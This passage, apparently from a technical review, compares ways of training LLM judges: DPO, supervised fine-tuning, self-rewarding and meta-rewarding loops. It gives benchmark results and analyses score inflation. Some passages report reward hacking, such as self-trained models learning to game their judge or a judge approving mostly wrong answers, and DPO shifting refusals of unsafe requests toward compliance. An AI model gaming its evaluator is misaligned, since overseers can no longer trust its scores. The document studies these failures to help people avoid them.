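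If the two judgments had identical rationales and differed only in the score, the rationale tokens would cancel, and the update would add w to the logit for 4, subtract w from the logit for 2 and leave the other scores' logits unchanged. Ten freely sampled judgments almost never include such a pair, but a developer can construct something close to it. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter judge that writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and then names the better of two answers. For each plan, they sampled several attempts at carrying it out and paired those that reached the right verdict with those that didn't. Both halves of a pair share the same plan, so it cancels, and the training acts only on the reasoning and the verdict. They also built pairs with the two answers in both orders,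 so that the judge wouldn't learn to favour whichever came first.

DPO can't identify which sentence of a rationale went wrong. It gives every token of the rejected judgment the same w, even in correct sentences, and a judgment that reaches the right score through a bad argument counts as chosen. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the final verdict as now the dominant way to train judges, and criticises it for the same problem of giving every token equal credit.

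DPO may also fail to make the chosen judgment more likely. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two judgments, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected judgment's probability falls faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this in a small model trained on ordinary chatbot preferences. The lost probability moves to other outputs. In the experiments of *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), some of it moved from refusals of unsafe requests to answers that complied with them.

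Judges are probably at risk of this, because *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) links the fall to pairs of similar texts, and two judgments of the same answer by the same model share their format, subject and much of their wording. One precaution is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen judgment. *Unintentional Unalignment* found that removing the most troublesome pairs before training worked better. Trivedi and colleagues don't report what happened to the probabilities of their chosen judgments, so it is unclear whether their judge had this problem.

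### Why the second round needs new judgments

Trivedi and colleagues used 5,000 answers in the first round. For the second, they took 500 answers, had the improved judge write ten new judgments of each, and built new pairs from those judgments. There are good reasons to build new pairs, although reusing the old ones would have taken less compute.

The first is that more training on the old pairs would change the model little. Suppose the first round raises the log-probability of a chosen judgment by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 20, a modest change if each has 150 tokens. With β at 0.1, the margin is now 3. The pair's weight in the gradient is therefore σ(−3), or about 0.047, which is less than a tenth of its starting value of 0.5.

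If the new round takes the latest judge as its reference model, every margin restarts from 0 and every weight w from β/2, which is 0.05 here. Old pairs would then push at full strength against judgments that the judge has already stopped writing, and this can do harm. Consider the other medical answer, which told the doctor to give all 780 mEq at once, and suppose that its label is 2. After the first round, the judge opens its rationale in one of three ways. For simplicity, treat each opening as a single token:

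| Opening of the rationale | Where it leads | Probability now | After pushing down the 1% opening | After pushing down the 90% opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the arithmetic | 4 | 90% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| Warns about the dose | 2 | 9% | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| Praises the answer's caution | 5 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The last two columns show the effect of one large step on the logits, with w and the learning rate together set to 1. An old pair rejects a mistake that the judge now makes 1 per cent of the time. Pushing that mistake down more than halves the probability of the correct opening, because most of the upward push goes to the token that is already most likely, which here leads to a wrong score. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this as the squeezing effect. A new pair is much more likely to reject the mistake that the judge makes 90 per cent of the time, and pushing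 that mistake down makes the correct opening more likely. In a real pair, training also pushes up the tokens of the chosen judgment, which would offset some of the damage.

The results from Trivedi and colleagues are weak evidence that sampling new answers between rounds of DPO helps. Two rounds on 5,500 answers in total reached 0.76 on RewardBench, while a comparison run of one round on 8,000 answers reached 0.73. But the first of the two rounds had already reached 0.75, with no resampling and fewer answers than the comparison run, so something else, perhaps chance, must account for most of the difference.

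In a cleaner test by Saha and colleagues, one round of DPO on 5,000 training examples gave their judge 92.3 per cent on RewardBench, and one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5. When they trained on the first 5,000, had the improved judge write the judgments for the other 17,000, and then trained on those, the score was 93.9 per cent. The extra data therefore added 0.2 points in a single round and 1.6 points when the improved judge wrote the judgments. Both runs used the same amount of data, but the comparison doesn't separate the new judgments from the other effects of a second round, such as the new reference model.

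Training on a judge's own rationales also seems to help without DPO. Chiang and colleagues first trained a judge on GPT-4's rationales, then had it write its own and replaced its scores with the labelled ones. Training a fresh copy of the model on these rationales raised the average correlation with the reference ratings by 0.094. They attribute the gain to removing a mismatch, since a judge trained only on GPT-4's rationales has to score answers after writing its own.

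### How much the judge improved

Trivedi and colleagues tested the judge on RewardBench and on two sets of single answers with a rubric for each. BiGGen Bench covers 77 tasks and has scores from both humans and GPT-4. Feedback Bench comes from the same process as the training data but has new rubrics. The RewardBench column below gives accuracy, and the others give correlations.

| Judge | RewardBench | BiGGen, human scores | BiGGen, GPT-4 scores | Feedback Bench |
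|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| After SFT | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| SFT, then more SFT on its own best judgments | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| DPO without SFT | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.55 | not reported |
| SFT, then first round of DPO | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| SFT, then both rounds of DPO | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The judge in the third row is the most informative comparison. Trivedi and colleagues again sampled ten judgments per answer and used the labels to pick a good one, but trained this judge on the good judgments alone. This did not improve the scores, while the first round of DPO added 7 points on RewardBench. The main difference is that DPO also learns from the rejected judgments. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives a possible reason why this helps. In its DPO experiments, the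 rejected texts had no clear effect on material like the training data but did shape the model's behaviour on unfamiliar material later in training. This could explain the gain on RewardBench, which is less like the judge's training data than Feedback Bench is, although DPO improved the results on both.

Compared with SFT alone, the two rounds added 0.07 on Feedback Bench, 0.05 on GPT-4's BiGGen scores and 0.03 on the human scores. The gain was smaller on tests further from GPT-4's way of scoring, so the judge probably learned, in part, how GPT-4 scores answers. On RewardBench, the judge got 0.88 on ordinary chat and 0.86 on safety after both rounds, up from 0.74 and 0.75 for the untrained model. But on the hard chat questions it got 0.56, the same as the untrained model, and guessing would give about 0.50.

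The gain from the second round is too small to be sure of. It is 0.01 on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs, so the sampling error is about 0.008 for a judge this accurate. The paper's tables are also inconsistent by 0.01, listing the SFT judge at both 0.68 and 0.69 and what appears to be the final judge at both 0.76 and 0.75. The second round added 0.02 on the human scores. It used only a tenth as many answers as the first, so a larger second round might have added more. Smaller gains after the first round may also be normal. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trained a judge of images and text over four rounds, reports an average gain of 10 per cent in the first round and about 3 per cent in each later one.

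An accuracy of 0.76 was not high even in 2024. According to Saha and colleagues, the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 84.0 per cent and GPT-4o scored 86.7. By May 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) described RewardBench as no longer useful for comparing the best reward models, because the top ones exceeded 95 per cent and some of its labels came from GPT-4. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder successor in which the judge must pick the correct answer from four.

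A better readout may improve a judge as much as this training does. The untrained Llama model got 79.3 per cent on RewardBench when Wang and colleagues used its expected score without a rationale. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the trained judge's, since the prompts and scales were different. Even so, a developer should try the expected score before running two rounds of DPO, and it would be useful to know how it affects a judge that has already been through them.

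### Why SFT comes first

DPO applied directly to the untrained model raised its RewardBench score only from 0.66 to 0.67. Its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 0.75 to 0.68, while its correlation with human scores on BiGGen rose from 0.39 to 0.44. For a judge meant to filter dangerous answers, the loss on safety would outweigh these gains.

Trivedi and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches the general task and DPO then refines it, but they don't test this explanation. The source of the pairs could also matter. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs sampled from the reference model. When that isn't possible, they recommend first fine-tuning the reference on the chosen texts to reduce the mismatch. The paper doesn't specify which model wrote the pairs in this test, but if they came from the fine-tuned judge, the untrained model was learning from judgments it would rarely have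 written.

Saha and colleagues found the same order useful in a much larger judge, with 70 billion parameters. On a smaller training set, SFT on correct judgments raised its RewardBench score from 84.0 to 86.8 per cent, and DPO then raised it to 90.5. They didn't report DPO alone, so this supports adding DPO after SFT but doesn't show that SFT was necessary.

### Choosing the margin and the labels

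The quality of the pairs made a large difference. Trivedi and colleagues compared several ways of building them:

| How the pairs were built | RewardBench | BiGGen, human scores | BiGGen, GPT-4 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, minimum margin 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Labels, minimum margin 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Majority vote, minimum margin 2 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| The judge's own assessment | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

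With the looser margin, the judge's correlation with human scores was 0.46, down from 0.49 before any DPO. Its accuracy on RewardBench still rose, so the training made it better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at rating them on a five-point scale.

Errors in the labels could explain this. Suppose that GPT-4 aimed for a 4 but wrote an answer that deserves a 3. With a minimum margin of 1, a judgment that gave a 4 can be chosen over one that gave a 3, which trains the judge to prefer the wrong score. With a minimum of 2, the worst case is a 4 chosen over a 2, where both are one point off. A label that is wrong by one point can therefore reverse a pair only when the minimum is 1. That minimum also makes most of the pairs near misses (16 of 24 in the example with a label of 4).

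Work on training chatbots points the same way, though there the margin is the difference in quality between two answers. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 answer pairs, with quality gaps of at least 3, exactly 2 and exactly 1. Larger gaps gave better results, which the paper attributes to the evaluator's mistakes affecting them less.

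A larger gap between the chosen and rejected answers is not always better. In *COIG-P* (2025), results improved as the minimum gap rose to 2.0 and then declined. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 answers to each prompt and got the best results by rejecting one about two standard deviations below the mean, instead of the worst. For a judge that scores from 1 to 5, there is another reason to keep the minimum gap at 2. No score is more than two points away from 3, so a minimum gap of 3 would remove every answer labelled 3 from the training data, and the judge would learn nothing about average answers.

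Majority voting replaces the label with the judge's own most common score. In the example with a label of 4, the most common score is also 4, so both methods produce the same pairs. They differ only where the judge's most common score is wrong, and there majority voting trains the judge to repeat its mistake. Using majority voting instead of true labels lowered the score by 3 points on RewardBench but only slightly on BiGGen. Majority voting with a margin of 2 did clearly better on BiGGen than true labels with a margin of 1, so the margin mattered more on that test than the source of the labels.

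Asking the judge to rate its own judgments from 1 to 5 worked worst, with no gain on RewardBench over SFT alone. Trivedi and colleagues found that the judge favoured judgments that had given higher scores, regardless of their quality, and preference pairs built from these ratings can inflate the judge's scores. Another variant, which Trivedi and colleagues call a "rationale-judge" without explaining how it differs, did somewhat better, at 0.71 on RewardBench and 0.51 on the human scores.

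### Better rationales or better scores?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the judge scores better because it reasons better. Three volunteers, none of them computer scientists, compared rationales without knowing which model had written them. They saw only cases where both models had given the same score, so that the score couldn't sway them. The volunteers preferred the DPO-trained judge's rationales to the SFT judge's in 55 per cent of cases, and to those of the judge trained on its own best judgments in 69 per cent. The paper's abstract highlights the average, 62 per cent. Only the comparison with the SFT judge shows what DPO added, and 55 per cent is a small preference.

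A better test of the argument is to stop the judge from writing a rationale. The paper's text reports that the DPO-trained judge then does significantly worse than the SFT judge, but its table shows the opposite:

| Judge | RewardBench, no rationale | RewardBench, with rationale | Human scores, no rationale | Human scores, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
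| SFT and DPO | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

On RewardBench, 5 of the 7 points that DPO added remain when the judge gives only a score, without a rationale. The preference pairs mainly train the rationale, but the judge uses the same weights to score an answer directly, so direct scoring improves too. However, DPO did not improve the correlation with human scores when the judge wrote no rationale. Writing a rationale seems to matter more for placing an answer correctly on the scale than for deciding which of two answers is better, though the differences are small and the tables have no error bars.

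Trivedi and colleagues also describe better rationales as a way to calibrate a judge. Their benchmark results can't establish that, because the correlations and RewardBench accuracy would be the same if every score were two points too low. The paper's histograms of scoring errors are more relevant, and they show that the DPO-trained judge gave exactly the labelled score more often than the SFT judge did. But the histograms cover only the scores the judges wrote, not the probabilities they gave to those scores, and training on pairs that only rank one judgment above another does little to keep those probabilities accurate.

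## Can a judge improve without human scores?

Trivedi and colleagues could sort good judgments from bad ones because every answer in their training data had a labelled score. A developer without labels needs another way to pick the better of two judgments, and the cheapest is to ask the model itself. Researchers have tried several forms of this since 2024. The judges often became better at comparing answers, but their scores could also drift upwards. The more reliable methods include some check from outside the model.

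### One model that answers and scores

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model write answers and score them, but people were still involved at the start. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgments. A model wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

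After that, the model supplied its own scores. It wrote four answers to each new question, gave each answer three scores out of 5, and averaged the three. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

These pairs only teach the model to answer questions, but its judging improved a little too. It agreed with human rankings on 78.7 per cent of pairs of human-written answers before DPO and 81.7 per cent after two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is itself a form of instruction following, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. The test set had only 541 examples, so part of the gain may be due to chance. The example judgments, which relied on human rankings, had raised agreement much more, from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent.

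The answers seemed to improve much more. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent. But the average answer also became more than twice as long, and judges tend to favour long answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method with a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its win rate rose from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent over three rounds. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the preference for long answers, rose from 23.5 to 26.7 per cent in the first round and then fell to 24.0, so most of the apparent gain came from length.

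### Judging the judgments

In July 2024, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, proposed training the judge as well. They argued that self-rewarding stalls because the model learns to answer but not to judge. Their model therefore had a third job, as a meta-judge that compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the better one. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the example judgments from Yuan and colleagues. Each round then used 5,000 questions and went as follows:

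1. The model writes seven answers to each question.
2. It judges every answer eleven times, with a rationale and a score out of 5 each time. This comes to about 385,000 judgments per round, and the average of the eleven scores becomes the answer's score.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a preference pair that teaches the model to answer. To keep answers from growing, the method chooses the shortest answer near the top and rejects the longest one near the bottom.
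4. For each question, the method selects the answer whose eleven scores vary most. Judgments that all agree would teach the judge little.
5. The meta-judge compares every pair of judgments of that answer in both orders, which takes 110 comparisons.
6. The results give each judgment an Elo score, named after the rating system in chess.
7. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores form a preference pair that teaches the model to judge. The method drops the pair if the chosen judgment is too long, because the meta-judge also favours length.
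8. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pairs.

The method also corrects for position bias, the meta-judge's tendency to favour a judgment because it comes first or second. A win from first place gets a weight equal to the share of all wins that went to second place, and vice versa. If the judgment in first place wins 60 per cent of the time, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6. A judgment that beats its rival in both orders gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the rival gets 0. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment comes first in both orders, each gets 0.4.

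The Elo scores come from the Bradley-Terry model. If B(m,n) is the weighted number of wins of judgment m over judgment n, the method finds the scores e that

maximise Σ B(m,n) · log σ(e(m) − e(n))

Wu and colleagues ran four rounds. They trained the judge only in the first two, because persistent position bias hindered further progress, and used only pairs of answers in the last two. The table compares the result with self-rewarding, to which they added the same kind of length control.

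| Stage | Length-controlled win rate, meta-rewarding | Length-controlled win rate, self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding judge's agreement with GPT-4 | Meta-rewarding judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 22.9% | 22.9% | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| After SFT on judgments | 25.5% | 25.5% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 26.9% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 30.4% | 61.6% | 66.6% |
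| Round 3 | 35.5% | 34.9% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 35.5% | 64.5% | 63.0% |

The win rate rose by 16.5 points, but self-rewarding raised it by 12.6 without training the judge. The two methods were only 0.6 points apart after the third round, and most of the final gap appeared in the fourth, when neither model was being trained to judge.

For the GPT-4 column, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. The self-rewarding model did just as well by the end, at 64.4 per cent. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, the meta-rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4 per cent of the time and the self-rewarding judge 53.0 per cent. With so few pairs, the sampling error is almost 4 points, so this is weak evidence that judging the judgments improved the judge.

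Agreement with human rankings peaked in the second round, then fell back to about its level before any DPO. Wu and colleagues think this is because the ranked answers in the test were written by people, while the model was learning from its own answers, which were increasingly different. They may be right, but the judge's scores had also changed by then.

### How the scores inflated

The higher-scoring judgment won 63.0 per cent of the meta-judge's comparisons in the first round and 97.7 per cent in the second. Over the two rounds of judge training, the average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. The original Llama model wrote the scored answers each time, so the average rose because the judge had become more generous, not because the answers had improved.

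The cause is a feedback loop. Suppose an answer deserves a 4, and its eleven judgments give three 3s, five 4s and three 5s. A meta-judge that favours high scores will probably rank a judgment with a 5 first and one with a 3 last. DPO then makes judgments that end in a 5 more likely, so the next round starts with higher scores. Nothing in the loop can show that a 5 is too high, whereas a label of 4 would prevent any judgment with a 5 from being chosen.

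DPO can turn a mild preference of 63 per cent into a large change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward difference of logit(0.63), or about 0.53. DPO's ideal solution multiplies the odds of the preferred judgment by exp(0.53/β), which is about 200 at the β of 0.1 used here. Real training stops well short of this, but even a fraction of that change would move the scores a long way.

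Wu and colleagues never trained the meta-judge on its own comparisons, so its growing bias must have come from the weights it shares with the other two roles. Its position bias also grew. When two judgments had the same score, it picked the first one 47.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 87.8 per cent in the second. By then it was choosing mostly by score, or by position when the scores tied, so the quality of the rationale can't have had much influence. Trivedi and colleagues saw a similar preference for high scores when their judge rated its own judgments.

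Inflation also makes it harder to tell answers apart. Suppose a judge gives only 4s and 5s, and the better of two answers gets a 5 more often. Training then multiplies the odds of a 5 by about 13 for both answers. The table shows how often the average of eleven scores ranks the two answers correctly.

| | Chance of a 5, better answer | Chance of a 5, worse answer | Better answer ahead | Tie | Worse answer ahead |
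|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before inflation | 60% | 40% | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| After inflation | 95% | 90% | 50% | 32% | 18% |

The better answer still has the higher expected score, but the difference has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.05, and eleven samples are too few to show it reliably. A filter with a threshold of 4.5 would also stop separating the two answers, because their expected scores, previously 4.6 and 4.4, are now both above it.

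The judge also began giving scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asked for whole points. Wu and colleagues note that these scores help separate answers near the top of the scale. But a readout that uses only the first digit would count a 4.9 as a 4.

### Pairs with a known order

Another option is to create answers whose ranking is known in advance. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a model slightly alter a question and write a good answer to the altered version. That answer should be a poor one for the original question. For example, the model might change the bicarbonate question to ask how much would fully correct the patient's deficit. The right answer, 780 mEq, would be dangerous advice for the first four hours.

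The judge saw the original question with both answers and wrote up to 15 judgments. Wang and colleagues kept one that picked the right answer and discarded the question if none did. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the judgments and repeated the process with the improved judge, for five rounds. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent. When they used about 10,000 human-labelled examples instead, the judge was better after one round (85.6 per cent, compared with 83.9) but levelled off at 87.0.

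The gains were smaller on some other tests. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, agreement with people rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent, but there may have been little room to improve, since GPT-4 got 79.1. On pairs from HelpSteer2, another set with human labels, accuracy rose from 65.5 to 71.0 per cent.

Saha and colleagues took most of their training pairs from this work. They added 4,141 maths problems, using wrong final answers to identify the worse solutions, and their judge beat the Self-Taught Evaluator by 3.9 points on RewardBench. The gains carried over less well to JudgeBench, which has harder questions and counts a verdict only if the judge is right with the two answers shown in either order. Training raised the score of the version based on Llama 3.1 from 50.3 to 50.9 per cent, and that of the version based on Llama 3.3 from 48.6 to 56.6 per cent.

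Training on known pairs avoids the score inflation of Meta-Rewarding because the judge picks a winner and never gives a score. But these judges also don't learn a scale, because the pairs show only which answer is worse, not whether it deserves a 2 or a 4. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that many self-trained judges still depend on people, through supervised training at the start, human-written questions or a scoring format that people designed.

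### Using what the model already knows

A DPO-trained model can compare two answers by writing a judgment, or a developer can compare them by computing the model's implicit reward for each. Zhou and colleagues found that in a self-rewarding model based on Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance.

They therefore trained the two methods to agree. Each method estimates the probability that the first answer in a pair is better. If one gives its preferred answer a probability above 70 per cent, training moves the other's estimate towards it. DPO then uses only the pairs on which both methods prefer the same answer. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8 to 24.9 per cent. It stayed near 10.7 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding and reached 15.9 per cent with a separate reward model.

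It is unclear how much of this comes from consistency. In the last round, leaving out the agreement training lowered the result to 22.7 per cent, and leaving out the selection of pairs lowered it to 22.4, but both are well above the 18.5 per cent at the start of that round. A better judging format could explain part of the difference. The new method compared answers in pairs and averaged four prompts, whereas the ordinary version scored answers one at a time. The ordinary version's scores were right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs that it could order.

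The two methods can also agree on a wrong answer, since both use the same model. On RewardBench, the pairs where they agreed had more accurate labels. But training them to agree makes them less independent, so their agreement could become less informative over time, though the results after three rounds don't show this.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of inconsistency, in which judges often misjudge answers to problems they can solve themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the wrong answer for 37.3 per cent of such problems. In one example, it correctly worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 10, then chose an answer of 4 over an answer of 10.

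To fix this, they trained the judge to solve the problem before giving its verdict. During reinforcement learning, the judge earned half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. The failure rate fell to 21.1 per cent, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from about 67 to 72.7 per cent. Rewarding only the verdict reduced the failure rate to 30.4 per cent, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5 per cent.

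Sun and colleagues call this self-evolution because no stronger model supplies the judgments, but they trained the judge using answer keys, human preference labels and a separate reward model for questions without a single right answer. The human labels mattered because learning to use its own maths didn't teach the judge what people prefer. When they trained it only on maths, its accuracy on human preferences fell from 60.4 to 54.7 per cent, and with the full mix it rose to 64.3.

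### When should training stop?

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea of a judge that learns from its own assessments. Their judge explains whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric and marks each one yes or no. A copy of the same model then scores the judge's reasoning, and that score is the only reward used to train the judge. After every training step, the copy gets the judge's new weights.

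In the first design, the checker also answered yes or no, and the reward was the share of yes answers. The average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but the judge's accuracy barely changed, from 72.9 to 73.0 per cent. Training had made the model more likely to write "yes", and because the checker used the same weights, it approved more judgments too. When the checker instead gave a single score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 72.4 to 78.7 per cent. These accuracies are higher than those in the main results below, so the difference between the two designs matters more than the exact figures.

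The new format delayed the problem but didn't remove it. To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues tested the judge and the checker every few steps on 100 prompts with human-verified labels. They combined the results into one number:

V = (A + 2 · (1 − e)) / 3

Here A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its four-point scale. The error counts double because training depends on the difference between two of the checker's scores, and both can be wrong. V peaked at 0.742 around step 130. Since A was about 0.737, this implies even the best checker was off by about one point on average.

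The table shows what happened to a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B when training continued to step 200. The first two rows use criteria from the same source as the training data, and the last two use outside benchmarks.

| Test | Untrained | Best V | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
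| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

A developer who watched only the hard criteria would have kept training and ended up with a judge worse than the untrained one on two of the four tests. The decline was much smaller in a 27-billion-parameter model, which improved on one benchmark. The reward never used the labels, so the method needs far fewer of them than ordinary training does, but it still needs people to check those 100 prompts.

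Other work supports stopping early. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained models on a judge's answers to questions about their outputs. At first this worked about as well as training on correct answers, but the models learned to game the judge if training went on too long. Stopping early or adding a few correct answers helped. In a more extreme case, described in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on answers to school maths problems, with reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while only 20 per cent were correct.

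The judge's initial accuracy also matters. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own scores for answers to safety questions, with GPT-5 as the outside judge. When the model's scores initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8 per cent of the time, the share of good answers rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent over three rounds. When the researchers flipped some of the correct scores to reduce agreement to 80.6 per cent, the gain almost vanished, and at 72.1 per cent the share of good answers fell by 13.3 points. The threshold was different for a smaller Llama model, so 85 per cent isn't a general rule.

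Most of that damage came from letting the judge change. Zhu and colleagues repeated the run at 72.1 per cent with a frozen copy of the judge. After the same first round, the share of good answers fell by only another 0.1 points, compared with 12.8 when the judge kept learning. In *RecurSE*, however, a frozen checker limited the judge's accuracy on the hard criteria, which reached only 62.7 per cent at the best checkpoint. Freezing a judge prevents it from picking up the model's new mistakes, but also its new skills. It is therefore safer to freeze the first judge when it is unreliable. A developer who lets the judge keep learning needs some trusted labels to notice when it starts to get worse.

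## Does preference optimisation train better judges than the alternatives?

A developer with trusted labels can use them to train a judge with DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), regression or reinforcement learning. DPO has usually beaten SFT when researchers used the same base model for both, mainly at picking the better of two answers. It is much less clear how DPO compares with regression and reinforcement learning, because researchers have rarely tested them side by side.

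The methods use different information from a label. Suppose an answer deserves a 5, and three judgments sampled from a judge end in scores of 5, 4 and 1.

| Method | What it learns from | What happens to the 4 and the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The judgment that gives a 5 | It ignores both |
| DPO | That judgment paired with a worse one | Either can be the rejected judgment, with the same starting weight |
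| Regression | The distance between the judge's expected score and 5 | A predicted 4 costs 1 and a predicted 1 costs 16, if the loss is the squared error |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for each judgment | Both get 0 if only an exact match earns a reward |

Requiring a minimum margin between the chosen and rejected scores can remove near misses from DPO training data. But the DPO loss doesn't depend on how wrong the rejected score was, so all the remaining pairs have equal weight at the start of training.

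### DPO and supervised fine-tuning

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, trained a judge called Con-J from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using about 120,000 human preferences for creative writing and 50,000 each for maths and code. The untrained model wrote eight judgments of each pair of answers, and the human preference determined which were right. Sometimes all eight reached the same verdict, which left no right and wrong judgments to contrast. Ye and colleagues therefore also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it write a judgment to match. Without these hints, accuracy fell from 72.4 to 61.3 per cent on creative writing and from 85.0 to 77.4 per cent on maths.

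Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, worked on a larger scale, with 680,000 pairs. Their SFR-Judge models rate single answers, compare two answers and check whether an answer meets a requirement. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 20 judgments of each example, and the training data contained three kinds of pair:

- Critique pairs, 70 per cent of the data, contrast a critique that reaches the right verdict with one that doesn't.
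- Verdict pairs, 15 per cent, leave out the critique. Only a few tokens of a long judgment settle the verdict, so these pairs train those tokens more directly.
- Deduction pairs, 15 per cent, reverse the task. The judge reads a correct judgment and has to reconstruct the answer it was about. The real answer is the chosen output, and a weaker model's attempt is the rejected one.

In the 8-billion-parameter version, leaving out the verdict pairs lowered average accuracy on comparisons from 80.9 to 76.3 per cent, even though the judge still wrote critiques during the test. Leaving out the deduction pairs lowered it by only 0.6 points.

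A third method, DeCert, also takes the quality of the rationale into account. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used it to train two 8-billion-parameter models, first with SFT on about 10,000 judgments and then with DPO on 8,000 pairs. The table shows how often each judge picked the better of two answers.

| Judge and base model | Test | Untrained | SFT only | With DPO |
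|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, Qwen2-7B | Creative writing | 53.6% | 54.6% | 72.4% |
| Con-J, Qwen2-7B | Maths | 63.4% | 64.2% | 85.0% |
| Con-J, Qwen2-7B | Code | 61.7% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
| SFR-Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | Seven benchmarks | 71.3% | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| DeCert, Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | 63.9% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| DeCert, Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.5% |

DPO helped every time, but the size of the gain varied a lot. SFT did almost nothing for Con-J, perhaps because the model was imitating judgments it could already write. SFT produced more than half of the total gain for DeCert, where some of the examples came from GPT-4o. The source of the examples can't be the whole explanation, though, since SFR-Judge learned from a much larger model and gained only 1.9 points from SFT.

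DPO also made DeCert's judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. The Qwen judge got 53.6 per cent of HelpSteer3 pairs right in both orders before training, 53.8 per cent after SFT and 62.9 per cent after DPO.

The gain was much smaller when the judge had to rate a single answer. SFT raised the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge's average correlation with reference ratings from 0.55 to 0.66, and DPO added only 0.02. Trivedi and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with 7 points from the first round of DPO on RewardBench but only 0.01 on human scores. The largest SFR-Judge fits it too. It averaged 84.3 per cent on comparisons, well ahead of GPT-4o's 76.8, but on single ratings the two were almost level, at 0.76 and 0.75. (For most of the comparison benchmarks, Wang and colleagues ran each judge with the answers in both orders and reported the better result, so all these accuracies are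 somewhat flattering.)

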